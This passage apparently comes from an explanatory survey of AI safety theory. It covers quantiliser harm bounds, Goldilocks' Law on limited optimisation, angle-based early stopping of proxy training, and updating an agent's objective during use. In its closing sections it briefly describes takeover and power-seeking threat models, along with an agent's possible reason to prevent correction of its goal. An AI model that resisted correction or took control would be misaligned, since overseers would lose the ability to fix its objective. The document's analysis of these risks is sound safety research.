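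Suppose the base distribution contains 10,000 equally likely plans and the quantiliser chooses at random from the top 1%. Each of those 100 plans becomes 100 times more likely, rising from a 1-in-10,000 chance to a 1-in-100 chance. No plan's chance can rise by more than that, so the expected harm from the agent's behaviour is at most 100 times the expected harm under the base distribution. This holds for any measure of harm that is never negative, even one the designers have not thought of. If a plan drawn from the base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophic blackout, a plan chosen by the quantiliser has at most a 1-in-10,000 chance. A maximiser would cause a blackout every time if a plan that causes one had the highest proxy reward.

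A quantiliser's safety comes entirely from its base distribution. Turner and Tadepalli proved that quantilisers still tend to keep their options open when the base distribution makes all options equally likely. A quantiliser that chose among all physically possible plans could therefore be dangerous, but one that chose among ordinary human plans would rarely take over the world, because people rarely carry out such plans.

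The bound weakens when an agent makes many choices. If it quantilises three successive decisions separately, the chance of a particular sequence can rise by a factor of 100 × 100 × 100, or one million. Choosing one complete plan at the start avoids this but prevents the agent from adapting along the way.

Quantilising can sacrifice very little performance in routine work. If plans have proxy rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, a quantiliser that chooses from the top 1% averages 99.5. The loss is much greater when the best plan is rare. If one plan in a million would cure a disease, the quantiliser chooses it at most once in 10,000 decisions, the same limit that applies to the blackout. People often want advanced AI to make such rare discoveries.

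The bound covers all kinds of harm, so a safe quantiliser would not show whether the danger it avoided was power-seeking. The bound also does not refute the frequency claim, because that claim is about optimal policies. But it does show that an agent with a badly wrong goal can be fairly safe if it chooses from plans that are rarely harmful and does not search too hard among them.

### A small amount of optimisation

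Marklund and colleagues prove information theorems for perfect optimisers and a more hopeful third theorem for limited ones. In this theorem, Goldilocks' Law, the agent starts equally likely to choose any of the policies that look best before anyone has learned about the environment. Optimisation then shifts probability towards policies with more proxy reward, while a KL penalty keeps the probabilities close to their starting values. At optimisation pressure k, each policy's probability is proportional to e^(k × proxy reward).

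The theorem states that, however little information about human preferences a proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy within that limit gives people more than the contemporary value at some positive level of optimisation pressure. The only condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value.

For the proof, Marklund and colleagues construct a proxy by adding random noise to a small multiple of the true reward. They can make the proxy contain arbitrarily little information by shrinking the multiple. As optimisation pressure increases from zero, true reward initially rises at a rate equal to that multiple times the average variance in true value among the starting policies. This rate is positive, so optimising the proxy slightly increases true reward on average.

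This can reverse quickly. Suppose, for example, that a million policies look equally good at first. Half have proxy and true rewards of 1. The rest have 0 for both, except one, which has a proxy reward of 10 and a true reward of −1.

| Pressure (k) | Chance of the harmful policy | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.71 |
| 1.5 | 54% | −0.17 |
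| 2 | 99% | −0.98 |

Developers who raised the pressure from 0 to 1 would see steady improvement and little warning of what would happen at 1.5. Even at 1, where the average result is close to its best, there is a 1.2% chance of the harmful policy, which would be unacceptable if the harm were catastrophic.

Goldilocks' Law does not give developers a way to find a safe level of optimisation pressure, and it does not cover every proxy. Marklund and colleagues also acknowledge that limiting optimisation limits how valuable the system can be. The theorem is consistent with the frequency claim, since the same goal can be helpful under slight optimisation and catastrophic under perfect optimisation. It provides no evidence for the causal claim because its agents never have to gain power.

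### When to stop training

Karwowski and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's law in reinforcement learning*, give a rule for when to stop optimising a proxy reward. They represent each policy as a point that records how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy earns more reward the further it lies in that direction. There is some angle between the directions of the proxy reward and the true reward.

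Training on the proxy moves the policy through this space, at first perhaps almost straight along the proxy's direction. Eventually the policy reaches the edge of what is possible and has to move along it, which still raises the proxy reward but may lower the true reward.

Suppose the designers know that the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward is at most 30°. If training moves the policy in a direction within 60° of the proxy's, that direction is within 90° of the true reward's, and the true reward does not fall. Beyond 60°, the true reward might fall, so the rule is to stop training there. The proxy reward would still be rising at that point, at half the rate it would if the policy could move straight in the proxy's direction.

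This rule guarantees that training on the proxy never makes the true reward worse, but the designers need a reliable limit on the angle, which is hardest to get in the cases that matter most. If a proxy ignores one catastrophic state among many, and that state dominates the true reward, the two directions can be almost at right angles, and the rule would then allow almost no training. The rule also has to be safe for every true reward within the angle, so it will often stop training when more would have helped.

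Like a quantiliser, an agent that stops early may avoid catastrophes of any kind, so its success would not confirm the causal claim. Still, the result is a reason to expect a wrong goal to be less dangerous when developers can bound the error and stop in time. The frequency claim does not cover such agents, because their policies are usually not optimal.

### Correcting the objective during use

All these limits assume a fixed objective. Marklund and colleagues suggest instead that the objective should keep being updated while the agent works, partly from evidence in the agent's surroundings. A house full of carefully repaired vases, for example, is evidence that the owner does not want them broken.

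Updates help only if they arrive before the damage becomes permanent. Suppose the reservoir system takes one unit of water a day from a river that holds four units, and the fish die if the river falls below one unit. Designers who check every three days can correct the objective in time. If a more capable system takes two units a day, the fish die on the second day, so the designers have to check daily. As agents become faster, people must either spend more time supervising them or make them wait for approval, and both reduce the benefit of using them.

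Updating the goal avoids relying on any one fixed goal, so it is compatible with the claim that most fixed goals are dangerous when an agent optimises them perfectly. But an agent that wants to achieve its current goal may have a reason to prevent the update, as Bostrom's argument about goal-content integrity suggests. Updating therefore works better if the agent also has little reason to take control, which attainable utility preservation was designed to ensure.

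Even if an agent never resists correction, people may correct its objective too late to prevent a catastrophe, such as a sudden blackout. The causal claim predicts that few catastrophes would happen this way, and that most would happen because the agent had taken away people's ability to correct it.
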